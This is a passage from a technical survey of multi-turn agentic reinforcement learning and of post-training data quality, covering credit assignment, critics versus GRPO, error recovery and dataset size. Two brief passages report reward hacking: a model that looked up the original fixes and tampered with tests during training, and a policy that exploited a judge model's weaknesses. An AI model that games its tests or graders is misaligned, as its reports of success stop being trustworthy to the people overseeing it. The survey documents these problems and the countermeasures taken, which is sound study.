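
A long answer differs from a multi-turn task because the model gets no new information while writing it. Even if it spends 100,000 tokens on a mathematics problem, everything after the prompt is its own text. A question with one tool call, such as a single web search, does bring in new information, but the model then just answers, without having to deal with the consequences of a series of earlier actions. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, complain that some researchers also call training on such questions multi-turn, which makes results hard to compare.

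A rollout's duration is a poor predictor of its number of turns. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run.

| Task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
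| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

### Dividing one reward among many actions

When the rollout ends, the training algorithm has to determine which actions to reinforce, often from one number. This is the credit assignment problem. In the example, a passing grade doesn't distinguish the first edit, which fixed one bug and introduced another, from the second, which fixed the new bug.

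The simplest approach is to give every action in a rollout the same credit. GRPO does this, and so does Microsoft AI's agentic training, which spreads the credit evenly over all tokens in all turns. This works on average because useful actions appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. But the algorithm may need many rollouts to separate the useful actions from those that happened alongside them.

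A critic can give more precise credit. This is the second network that PPO trains, and it estimates the reward that the policy can expect from any point in a rollout. If V_t is its estimate before turn t and R is the final reward, the change over a turn is

δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t, or R − V_t for the last turn.

The credit for the turn also includes later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time:

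A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

When λ is 0, a turn gets credit only for the immediate change in the critic's estimate. When λ is 1, the sum simplifies to R − V_t, so the final reward counts in full.

Suppose a rollout has three turns, and the tests run automatically after each edit. The table compares the critic's credit with GRPO's, assuming a group mean of 0.25 and no division by the standard deviation.

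| Turn | Critic's estimate before it | GRPO | Critic, λ = 0 | Critic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edit, which causes a new bug | 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Second edit, which fixes it | 0.4 | +0.75 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Final summary | 0.9 | +0.75 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Only the critic with λ at 0 discourages the faulty edit. But this setting assigns credit entirely from the critic's estimates, so any error in them directly affects the update. A higher λ reduces this risk but assigns credit less precisely.

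The critic can assign credit to each token or to each turn. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a critic's estimates in 2,048 rollouts of a search agent. In the median rollout, 89.5% of the variance in these estimates was between turns rather than within them. That suggests that assigning credit per turn loses little of what the critic has learned, though the critic's estimates may be wrong.

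Assigning credit per turn also helps the final reward reach early actions. If λ is 0.99 and applies once per turn, the reward keeps 82% of its weight after 20 turns. If it applies once per token, the reward keeps 37% after 100 tokens and practically nothing after 10,000. Ren and colleagues' method calculates credit by turn, then adjusts it slightly for individual tokens without changing the turn's average. They report gains over other methods on search, tool-use and automation tasks.

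Another way to assign credit by turn is to compare rollouts that pass through the same state. If two rollouts reach the same square on a map, and only the one that then goes left reaches the goal, going left gets the credit. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, GiGPO. One task was FrozenLake, a game of crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. With only a quarter of the usual turns, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO solved 38.4% of the maps in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 28.7% after training with GRPO. On BFCL, a test of calling software tools, the figures were 3.4% and 2.5%. Rollouts often reach the same state on a small map, but they probably do so much less often in realistic tasks.

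### Rewards along the way

Developers can also reward progress before the task is finished. Wang and Ammanabrolu tried this in TextWorld, a set of text adventures in which the agent explores rooms and uses objects. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 29% of the games before training. RLOO, one of the two algorithms they used, has no critic and compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group.

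| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The most frequent rewards worked well with both algorithms. But with rewards about every three steps, PPO did not improve the model, even though less frequent rewards had helped. Extra rewards can evidently do harm, and it is hard to predict when they will.

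The same researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks. With a reward only for passing every test, it scored 4.2%, compared with 4% before training. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it scored 22%. This reward gives a rollout that passes most tests a higher score than one that passes none, so GRPO can learn even from a group in which no rollout passes every test. It still scores the rollout as a whole, so it doesn't identify which turns were useful.

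The gain may come partly from how performance was measured. The paper calls its SWE-Gym score a success rate in some places and a test-suite passing ratio in another. If the score is the share of tests passed, the second reward trained the model directly on that measure. Rewards based on tests written by other models worked less well, with scores of 7.2% and 9.3%.

Realistic tasks rarely come with a reliable score for each step. On FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move, and rewards based on those values made the agent much better with few turns. They also had GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong model, rate each action, but its ratings were not consistently good across tasks.

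### When a critic is worth its cost

Training a critic uses compute that could generate more rollouts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. It gave both methods the same number of rollouts per update and varied that number widely.

In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the direction of improvement estimated from a single rollout is the reward multiplied by a sum with one term for each action. If the reward stays between 0 and 1, the upper limit on the variance of this estimate grows in proportion to the number of actions. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the variance, so a task with ten times as many actions may need ten times as many rollouts per update.

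Wei and colleagues measure how closely an update's direction matches the ideal one, with 1 for a perfect match. For B rollouts, the expected match is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B).

Here ν measures the noise, and c is the match the method would reach with unlimited rollouts. A critic usually lowers ν, but its errors also lower c. Suppose GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 4,000, while PPO has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 1,000.

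| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 2,048 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 4,333 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

PPO is ahead when rollouts are scarce, and GRPO overtakes it once there are enough of them to average out the noise.

The researchers tested this account on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the ideal direction from about two million rollouts. When they lengthened each rollout from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise rose from 13 to 533 in a pendulum task and from 144 to 4,032 in a running-robot task. These are increases by factors of 41 and 28, close to the fortyfold increase in length. In the pendulum task with 5 actions, four rollouts per update were enough for GRPO to beat the PPO version that relied most on its critic. With 25 actions it needed 256 rollouts, and with 200 actions it needed 65,536.

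The agents in the study were Qwen models with 4 billion parameters that used a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. With 128 or 512 rollouts per update, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points. With 2,048 rollouts, all versions scored within 0.6 points of one another. PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the compute, 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute.

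Each terminal result comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. The critic also had access to the grading tests and the correct final state, which made its job easier. The results suggest that a critic mainly substitutes for rollouts. A laboratory that can run thousands of rollouts per update may not need a critic for tasks of 64 turns, but at 249 turns, a length the study did not test, training without a critic could need many more rollouts to match training with one.

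Wang and Ammanabrolu's results also favor PPO. On the simplest TextWorld games, PPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15% to 88%, while RLOO reached 51% and GRPO only 18%. They recommend both PPO and GRPO over RLOO, but RLOO beat GRPO in three of their four comparisons. The gap between RLOO and GRPO is surprising because both compare rollouts within a group. For groups of the same size, their advantage estimates differ only by a constant factor and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Other training settings may explain much of the gap, so this evidence isn't enough to rule out GRPO.

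### Small error rates over 249 turns

If any mistake caused failure and mistakes were independent, a policy that gets each turn right with probability p would complete n turns with probability p^n. The table applies this formula to the software rollouts in Microsoft AI's chart.

| Reliability per turn | Success over 249 turns | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 69 turns |
| 99.5% | 29% | 138 turns |
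| 99.9% | 78% | 693 turns |

Raising per-turn accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would add less than a point to the score on a single-turn test, but it would add 70 points to the chance of completing a 249-turn task. Each time the error rate halves, the length of task the policy can complete half the time roughly doubles. Further training could therefore allow an agent to complete much longer tasks even when single-turn scores have almost stopped rising. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect multi-turn training to keep improving agents with more investment.

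Most mistakes are not fatal, though. In the bug-fixing example, the first edit was wrong and the rollout still succeeded. At 99% reliability, a policy makes about 2.5 mistakes in 249 turns on average, and 92% of rollouts contain at least one. If the policy recovers from a share r of its mistakes, the chance of success becomes

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^249.

Recovering from half of the mistakes raises success from 8% to 29%, and recovering from nine in ten raises it to 78%. Better recovery can therefore help as much as making fewer mistakes. This calculation ignores the extra turns that recovery takes, which matter when the agent has a tight turn limit. It also assumes that mistakes are independent, but an agent that misunderstands a task at the start may get every later step wrong.

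### Recovery from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues tested which of these two skills multi-turn training improves. They mainly used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Besides FrozenLake and BFCL, the tasks included DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees the test results and revises it. In InterCode-SQL, it queries databases.

They first repeated Yue and colleagues' test of whether training adds abilities. This time the trained agents stayed ahead of the base models at up to 128 attempts per task. The result held for two models from outside the Qwen3 family and on Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks. This is fairly good evidence that multi-turn training expands what small models can do in practice.

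But the advantage depended on how many turns the agents had. The table shows the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts, first with a quarter of the maximum turns and then with all of them. The researchers designed BudgetMix, a variant of the training, to address this problem.

| Task | Maximum turns | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
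| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3%, 61.6% | 28.7%, 72.4% | 37.6%, 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0%, 48.3% | 29.2%, 59.0% | 38.1%, 61.2% |
| BFCL | 24 | 3.0%, 26.4% | 2.5%, 30.2% | 8.5%, 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 23.1%, 33.5% | 23.1%, 46.0% | 28.9%, 47.5% |

Ordinary GRPO improved every score when all the turns were available, but none when only a quarter were. Under the tighter limit, three scores fell slightly or moderately, and the 8-billion-parameter model got worse on all four tasks. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but both models were well below the highest possible score.

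The researchers then compared single actions. They took situations from the middle of rollouts and sampled 16 next actions from the 4-billion-parameter model before training and 16 after. On FrozenLake, they scored each move by its exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. On DeepCoder-MT, they scored each program by the share of tests it passed.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
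| Situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from there, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from there, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

So the trained model's ordinary actions were no better on average, and perhaps slightly worse, but its actions after a mistake were clearly better. It also did better late in a rollout than early. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for complete rollouts rose by 0.331, while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097.

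These measurements used artificial mistakes, which may be easier to notice than a model's own. On FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move away from the goal, and on DeepCoder-MT, they had a weaker model damage the program. Useful steps may also receive low scores. For example, an agent that can submit ten programs may reasonably try an incomplete one to see which tests fail, but that step would receive a low score.

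An analysis of probabilities on Terminal-Bench fits the idea that training mainly improves long sequences. The untrained model gave the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But over a whole successful rollout, the trained model was about 10^99 times as likely as the untrained one to produce the same text. This ratio covers the written reasoning as well as the actions, so it isn't directly comparable with the result for individual actions. Even so, small changes in probability at each step can turn a successful rollout that the untrained model would almost never produce into a common one.

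The agents' weakness under tight turn limits seems to come partly from their training. With a generous limit, an agent that wastes ten turns and recovers gets the same reward as one that wastes none. BudgetMix draws a different limit for each task, from 10% to 100% of the usual number of turns, and the prompt states how many remain. Unfinished tasks get no reward. Across both model sizes and three algorithms, this added an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and about 1.3 with all of them. It also largely prevented the decline in single-step quality. Developers can therefore train to some extent for reliable single actions, for example in an agent that can make payments, but rewarding task completion won't necessarily produce them.

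### Transfer to other tasks

Investment in environments is more useful if agents learn skills that carry over to new environments. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in TextWorld, where they could set the number of rooms, the number of objects and the length of the shortest solution. They trained the model with PPO on one kind of game and tested it on others.

| Training games | Success with 8 rooms, 12 objects, 4 steps | Success with 4 rooms, 6 objects, 8 steps |
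|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1% |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects, 4 steps | 27% | 12% |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects, 4 steps | 51% | 21% |
| Same kind as the test | 51% | 59% |

Agents trained in a large house with few objects did as well on games with more objects as agents trained directly on those games. Transfer to games with longer solutions was much weaker. The best model trained on four-step games solved only 21% of eight-step games, compared with 59% after training on eight-step games. If this holds for larger models, developers can't rely on short tasks alone to train agents for long ones.

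A few demonstrations (worked examples) helped a lot with the longer games. The researchers assumed that one demonstration costs as much as ten reinforcement learning rollouts and gave each recipe the same total budget. On the eight-step games, using the whole budget on rollouts produced 11% success, using it on 100 demonstrations produced 55%, and using it on 60 demonstrations followed by 400 rollouts produced 59%. The researchers call that mixture the best balance, but 80 demonstrations and 200 rollouts produced only 35%. The results are too erratic to identify a best ratio, though they show much more clearly that having some demonstrations helps.

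More varied training tasks also helped. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the researchers kept the amount of data fixed and changed the number of task types. On tests covering all six types, agents trained on one type succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 80% for agents trained on four types and 74% for agents trained on all six. The agents trained on four types also beat those trained on one type at that one type of task, by 82% to 63%. On SWE-Gym, training on five software projects instead of one raised the score across all five from 11% to 22%, but there were only 25 test tasks, so a single task changes the score by four percentage points.

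The number of steps an agent may take during training also matters. On the simplest TextWorld games, which need four steps, success was 55% with a limit of six steps, 73% with eight and 88% with 16. That is a 15-point gain between eight and 16 steps, although Wang and Ammanabrolu describe gains beyond eight as negligible. On SWE-Gym, the score rose from 3% to 22% when the researchers allowed 40 tool calls instead of 10. They also doubled the text limit, so the extra calls may not account for the whole gain.

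### Microsoft AI's agentic run

The coding and tool-use specialist for MAI-Thinking-1 is the best-documented large-scale example of this training. Microsoft AI built 265,617 verified software environments from 94,044 code repositories, and more than 150 synthetic tool-use environments with 130,000 tasks. In the software tasks, the model had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The tool-use environments often had more than 50 tools, such as functions for booking travel or managing stock.

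Microsoft AI used the same version of GRPO as for science and mathematics, with no critic. It presents the run as one of its sustained log-linear improvements, measured by pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified. The finished model, after merging and further training, scored 73.5% on that benchmark and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. Giving every token equal credit can therefore work for long software tasks when a laboratory can run enough rollouts. The run doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more training and how much came from more or better environments.

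Microsoft AI also mixed science, mathematics and competitive programming problems into the training. These problems made the run more stable and improved the model's performance on software and tool-use tasks. Training on agentic tasks neither helped nor hurt single-answer performance in science and mathematics. These results are useful for planning because a mathematics rollout takes about a thirteenth as long as a software rollout in Lambert's chart.

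The finished model scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, although none of its training environments specifically targeted terminal tasks. This is good evidence of some transfer, since the model had learned to run commands only while repairing software. Stronger models scored up to 75.1%, but differences in their base models and training could explain the gap.

### The price of longer rollouts

A pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit of information, whether the rollout took one turn or 249. At the median times in Microsoft AI's chart, a machine slot that runs one rollout after another would produce about 206 mathematics results a day, but about 15 software results. Partial credit and critics can extract more information from each rollout without making it faster.

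Rollouts also finish at different times. In a talk published by AI Engineer, the company Applied Compute described a run in which 99% of the samples took about 40 seconds and the last 1% took another 80 seconds. If training had to wait for every sample, the processors would be mostly idle for 80 of the roughly 120 seconds.

Developers can avoid the wait by continuing to train while slow rollouts finish. Those rollouts then come from an older version of the policy, and learning from them can destabilise training. Microsoft AI discards any rollout more than 40 training steps out of date. It also found that the longest rollouts, which usually come from the hardest problems, go out of date the most, and it lowered the learning rate to compensate. A strict age limit therefore tends to discard the rollouts that took the most compute and may be the most useful for training.

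Processing a long history takes a lot of compute. If each of 249 turns adds 400 tokens, the final history is about 100,000 tokens long, but a system that reprocessed the whole history at every turn would process about 12.5 million. Microsoft AI stores earlier calculations, so 97% to 98% of the text in its multi-turn prompts needs no reprocessing. Generating rollouts still takes most of the compute. In Wei and colleagues' terminal runs, it took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours, not counting the CPUs that ran the environments.

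Training can also become unstable, because the mismatch between the inference and training engines can build up over long rollouts. It can also fail when the model's initial demonstrations come from a different domain. When Wang and Ammanabrolu taught a model with household demonstrations and then trained it on text adventures, or did the reverse, its performance quickly collapsed.

Developers have to build each task and its checker, and each rollout also needs its own working copy of the environment. An agent that can act on its environment also has more ways to cheat. Microsoft AI found its model searching the web and the project's saved history for the original programmer's fix, and tampering with tests. The company restricted internet access, removed later changes from the history and restored the test files before grading, but it still uses language models and human reviewers to look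 for new tricks. The work of building, running and securing environments grows with their number and variety, so a developer can't scale multi-turn training just by buying more processors.

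## Data quality: what it means and whether it scales

Building more environments helps only if their tasks are worth learning from, and the same is true of adding example answers or mathematics problems. Developers often say that data quality matters more than quantity. That claim is hard to test because "quality" covers several properties, and improving one can make another worse.

### Five properties

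| Property | How to measure it | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of answers that pass a check | The checker |
| Difficulty | Share of attempts that the model gets right | The model and its token limit |
| Diversity | Number of different topics, sources or methods | How finely researchers divide them |
| Coverage | Share of the intended uses that have examples | What people will ask the model to do |
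| Closeness | Probability that the model gives to the example's text | The model |

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, reviewed more than 150 studies and concluded that nobody can judge a dataset's quality from the data alone. The same problem can be impossible for one model, useful for another and trivial for a third.

Broadening what the training data covers can help a great deal, even with only a few new examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 1,000 single questions and answers, then held conversations with it. The model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 example conversations to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46.

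The best evidence that these properties conflict comes from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments on SFT data for reasoning. In most of them, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples with answers from DeepSeek-R1.

In one experiment, filtering answers for correctness didn't help. From 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, the researchers kept either a random half or a half that a GPT model had marked correct. Training on the random half gave an average score of 64.8% on mathematics tests, compared with 61.4% for the checked half. One plausible reason is that wrong answers are more common on hard problems, so removing them makes the training set easier.

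Diversity gave mixed results. Drawing programming questions from the two best sources led to an average score of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for 16 sources. But each added source had ranked lower than the ones before it, so the extra variety came with worse questions. Zhou and colleagues compared two sources with good answers and got better results from StackExchange, which has more varied questions, than from wikiHow, where every question asks how to do something.

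A stronger model can be a worse teacher. A student model trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better than one trained on DeepSeek-R1's, even though R1 itself did better than QwQ on most of the tests. QwQ belongs to the same model family as the student, so its answers may have been closer to what the student would write, but Guha and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In training data for agents, correctness can conflict with coverage. Li and colleagues warn that developers often clean up successful rollouts by deleting failed actions and retries. An agent trained on the cleaned rollouts gets no examples of recovering from mistakes, the skill that multi-turn training seems to improve most.

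### Shifting, steepening or raising a curve

Better data could change the power law R = A − D / N^B, where N is the number of examples, in three ways. It could make each example worth several ordinary ones, increase the exponent B, or raise the ceiling A. The table shows invented scores for each case, with a ceiling of 70 and an exponent of 0.25 for ordinary data.

| Examples | Ordinary data | Each example worth four | Exponent of 0.35 | Ceiling of 80 |
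|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 47.5 | 54.1 | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| 100,000 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 66.4 | 71.1 |

If quality only multiplies the effective number of examples, the better set needs a quarter as many to reach any given score, and its lead shrinks as both sets approach the same ceiling. If quality makes the curve steeper, the saving grows with the size of the set, from a factor of 2.5 at 10,000 examples to 6.3 at 100,000. If quality raises the ceiling, the better set keeps its lead after both curves flatten. Researchers who stopped at 10,000 examples could not distinguish the last two cases.

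Guha and colleagues plotted scores at dataset sizes from 316 to 31,600 examples after each improvement to their recipe. Each improvement generally raised scores across the whole range, with the largest gains from better question sources, question filtering and the choice of teacher model. Scores were still rising at the largest size, so these results don't identify a ceiling.

Developers can't raise data quality indefinitely by being more selective. If the quality of candidate examples followed a bell curve, keeping the best tenth would raise the average by 1.75 standard deviations, the best hundredth by 2.67 and the best thousandth by 3.37. Each step requires ten times as many candidates for every example kept and adds less than the one before.

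### A thousand good examples

*LIMA* made the case for small datasets in 2023. Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, most of them from public websites and about 200 written by the researchers. People rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a similar model trained on 52,000 examples.

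In a separate test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many examples from the same filtered source. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 6, and the grade didn't improve with more examples. Filtering the source had raised it by half a point. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format and style to use.

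Two projects extended the argument to reasoning in 2025. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same original model instead on 100,000 examples from another collection lowered its score from 16.5% to 6.5%, while training it on 114,000 examples from an early OpenThoughts set raised its score to 50.2%.

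The result depended heavily on the starting model. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 problems, it scored only 10.0%. The newer model was pretrained on far better mathematical text, which supports the view that the small set drew out skills it already had. Its pretraining may also have included more problems like those on the test. The experiments with random rewards raised the same concern about other Qwen models.

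The second project, *s1* (2025), selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and diversity. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave much worse results. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7, and the paper describes the small set as extremely competitive with it. But on one test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 points in favor of the small set to 20 points in favor of the full pool, which is too wide to rule out a large benefit from the other 58,000 examples.

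*LIMO* has a similar gap. Ye and colleagues compared their 817 problems with larger sets that other people had chosen by other methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether 8,000 problems of the same quality would have worked better.

### A million examples

*OpenThoughts* provides the opposing evidence. The table shows four generations of data from the project and its predecessor, each used to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

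| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% |

OpenThoughts had nearly seven times as many examples as Bespoke-Stratos, largely from the same sources, and its score was twice as high. OpenThoughts3 had only a fifth more examples than OpenThoughts2 but scored 14.6 points higher, probably mostly because of its better recipe. So quantity and quality both helped, and a developer who had stopped at 1,000 examples would have missed most of the improvement.

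These results and the small-set results can both hold, because examples teach some things much faster than others. Every example in a good set demonstrates the same format and the same habit of checking one's work, so a few hundred may be enough to teach them, but a particular technique may appear in only a few examples. If a technique is useful in one problem out of 5,000, a random set of 1,000 problems has an 18% chance of including such a problem, while a set of 31,600 is almost certain to include one. A strong 32-billion-parameter model may already be able to use the technique and need to learn only the habit, but a 7-billion-parameter model may have to learn both.

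*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar split in reinforcement learning. It describes a model trained on chat prompts with a learned reward.

| Chat prompts | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 |
| 1,000 | 34.8 | 76.4 |
| 3,000 | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| 5,000 | 61.2 | 79.2 |

Most of the gain in mathematics came from the first 1,000 prompts, as we would expect if training was bringing out an existing skill. Scores for open-ended answers kept rising, unlike the helpfulness grades in *LIMA*. However, the model went through each set the same number of times, so it also trained for longer on the larger sets.

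### Problems that a model solves sometimes

Problem difficulty affects imitation and reinforcement learning differently. In one imitation experiment by Ye and colleagues, training on 500 hard competition problems gave an AIME score 16 points higher than training on 500 easy ones. A problem that the student always fails is still useful for imitation because the teacher supplies a solution, but it is useless for RLVR, which supplies none.

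The variance of the reward makes this more precise. If a policy solves a problem with probability p and gets a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

| Success rate | Variance | Chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 8% |

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call this variance learnability. For a small update, the expected improvement is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the squared length is at most

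G × p(1 − p),

where G measures how strongly the policy's answers respond to changes in its parameters. For the same G, the limit is about 25 times as high at a success rate of 50% as at 1%. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reaches the same advice by showing that noise swamps the gradient when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

The formula gives only an upper limit, because a policy that guesses on a badly worded yes-or-no question also succeeds half the time but has nothing to learn from it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the dependence on p in theory, but most groups of answers to very easy or very hard problems are still unanimous, and the policy learns nothing from them.

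Foster and colleagues tested the idea on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At each step, they sampled eight answers to each of several candidate problems, then trained on the quarter of the problems with the highest variance. The models matched ordinary training's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports better results than plain GRPO with fewer than half the updates.

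Fewer steps don't always mean less compute. In one of Foster and colleagues' setups, generating the extra answers raised the time per step only from 220 to 280 seconds, because generation was fast. If generation took 80% of the time, as it can with long answers, sampling four times as much would make each step take 3.4 times as long and cancel the benefit of taking fewer steps. Microsoft AI avoided much of this extra compute by using 16 trial attempts per problem.

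### Keeping the problems hard enough

A good set of training problems becomes less useful as the model learns to solve them. When the model's success rate on a problem rises from 50% to 95%, the variance of its pass/fail results falls by about four fifths. Foster and colleagues saw this on GSM8K, where one model approached 95% accuracy on the training problems, so they had to search through eight candidates for every problem they used, instead of four.

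Difficulty ratings go out of date for the same reason. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) warns that estimates of a policy's success rate can become outdated as the policy changes. Nvidia updated its reinforcement learning data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) with recent collections and measured the model's rewards on them before training.

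Filtering once at the start can also discard problems too early. The method in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) removes problems that the model never solves in a fixed number of attempts. Some of these may become solvable later in training, when harder problems are most useful, so a developer would do better to set them aside and retest them.

### When more prompts make things worse

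In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found that adding 5 million prompts to their original 1 million didn't improve performance. They trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO, using rewards from checkers and from a judge model that compared each answer with a reference.

The judge scored the answers to about 90% of the new prompts above 0.5, which meant it rated them better than the reference. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited the judge's weaknesses.

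They therefore added only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, to the original million. On their harder test set, this raised the larger model's overall score from 34.0 to 35.1. Starting the training with coding and mathematics prompts raised it to 35.4. In a human evaluation, the two changes together raised the score from 64.4 to 67.6.

Using 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the smaller model noticeably worse. The researchers conclude that good prompts are scarce. But they ranked prompts by score, so each increase added prompts on which the policy was more likely to exploit the judge. The experiment is good evidence that relaxing a filter can do harm, but weak evidence about the effect of adding a million more prompts as good as the first 500,000.

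The harm also seems to depend on the reward. Results improved slightly when the researchers put back the mathematics and logic prompts that the filter had removed. The damaging prompts were mainly for creative writing and role-play, where there was no known right answer to compare with. A prompt that is good training data with a reliable checker can therefore be bad training data with a judge that the policy can fool.

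### Training on a few hundred problems

Many developers have too few problems to discard 90% of them. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) tested RLVR with 100 to 500 problems. They wrote programs to generate three kinds of puzzle and rated each puzzle's difficulty by how many of ten language models solved it. Then they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either easy puzzles or an equal mix of easy, medium and hard ones.

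| Kind of puzzle | Untrained | 100 puzzles | 200 puzzles | 500 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

On the counting puzzles, training on 100 mixed puzzles worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, so the paper claims that mixed data can be five times as efficient. The comparison with 100 easy puzzles is less informative because that run became unstable and its final model scored below the untrained one.

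Easy data worked better for the graph puzzles. Hard puzzles had larger graphs, and the model often reached its limit of 2,048 tokens before giving an answer that the checker could read. With a higher limit, the hard puzzles might have been useful.

The fall from 44.2% to 35.5% as the mixed counting set grew doesn't show that more data is harmful. Every counting run had 300 steps, so the model saw each puzzle in the 500-puzzle set a fifth as often as each puzzle in the 100-puzzle set, and its validation score was still rising when training ended. Tan and colleagues found that repeating data does little harm up to about 25 passes, which also suggests the small sets had an advantage here. Bauer and colleagues ran each setting only once, and with 200 test puzzles, chance alone can move a score by about 7 points either way. The low-data results are a reason to include a range of difficulties,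 but they don't establish how much data a developer needs.

### A theory of small and large datasets

In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (ICML 2026), Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni try to explain why SFT often works with small datasets while reinforcement learning seems to need large ones. They study a simple task in which a model sees pairs of inputs and outputs related by hidden weights and has to work out the weights. Pretraining covers some kinds of input well and others poorly.

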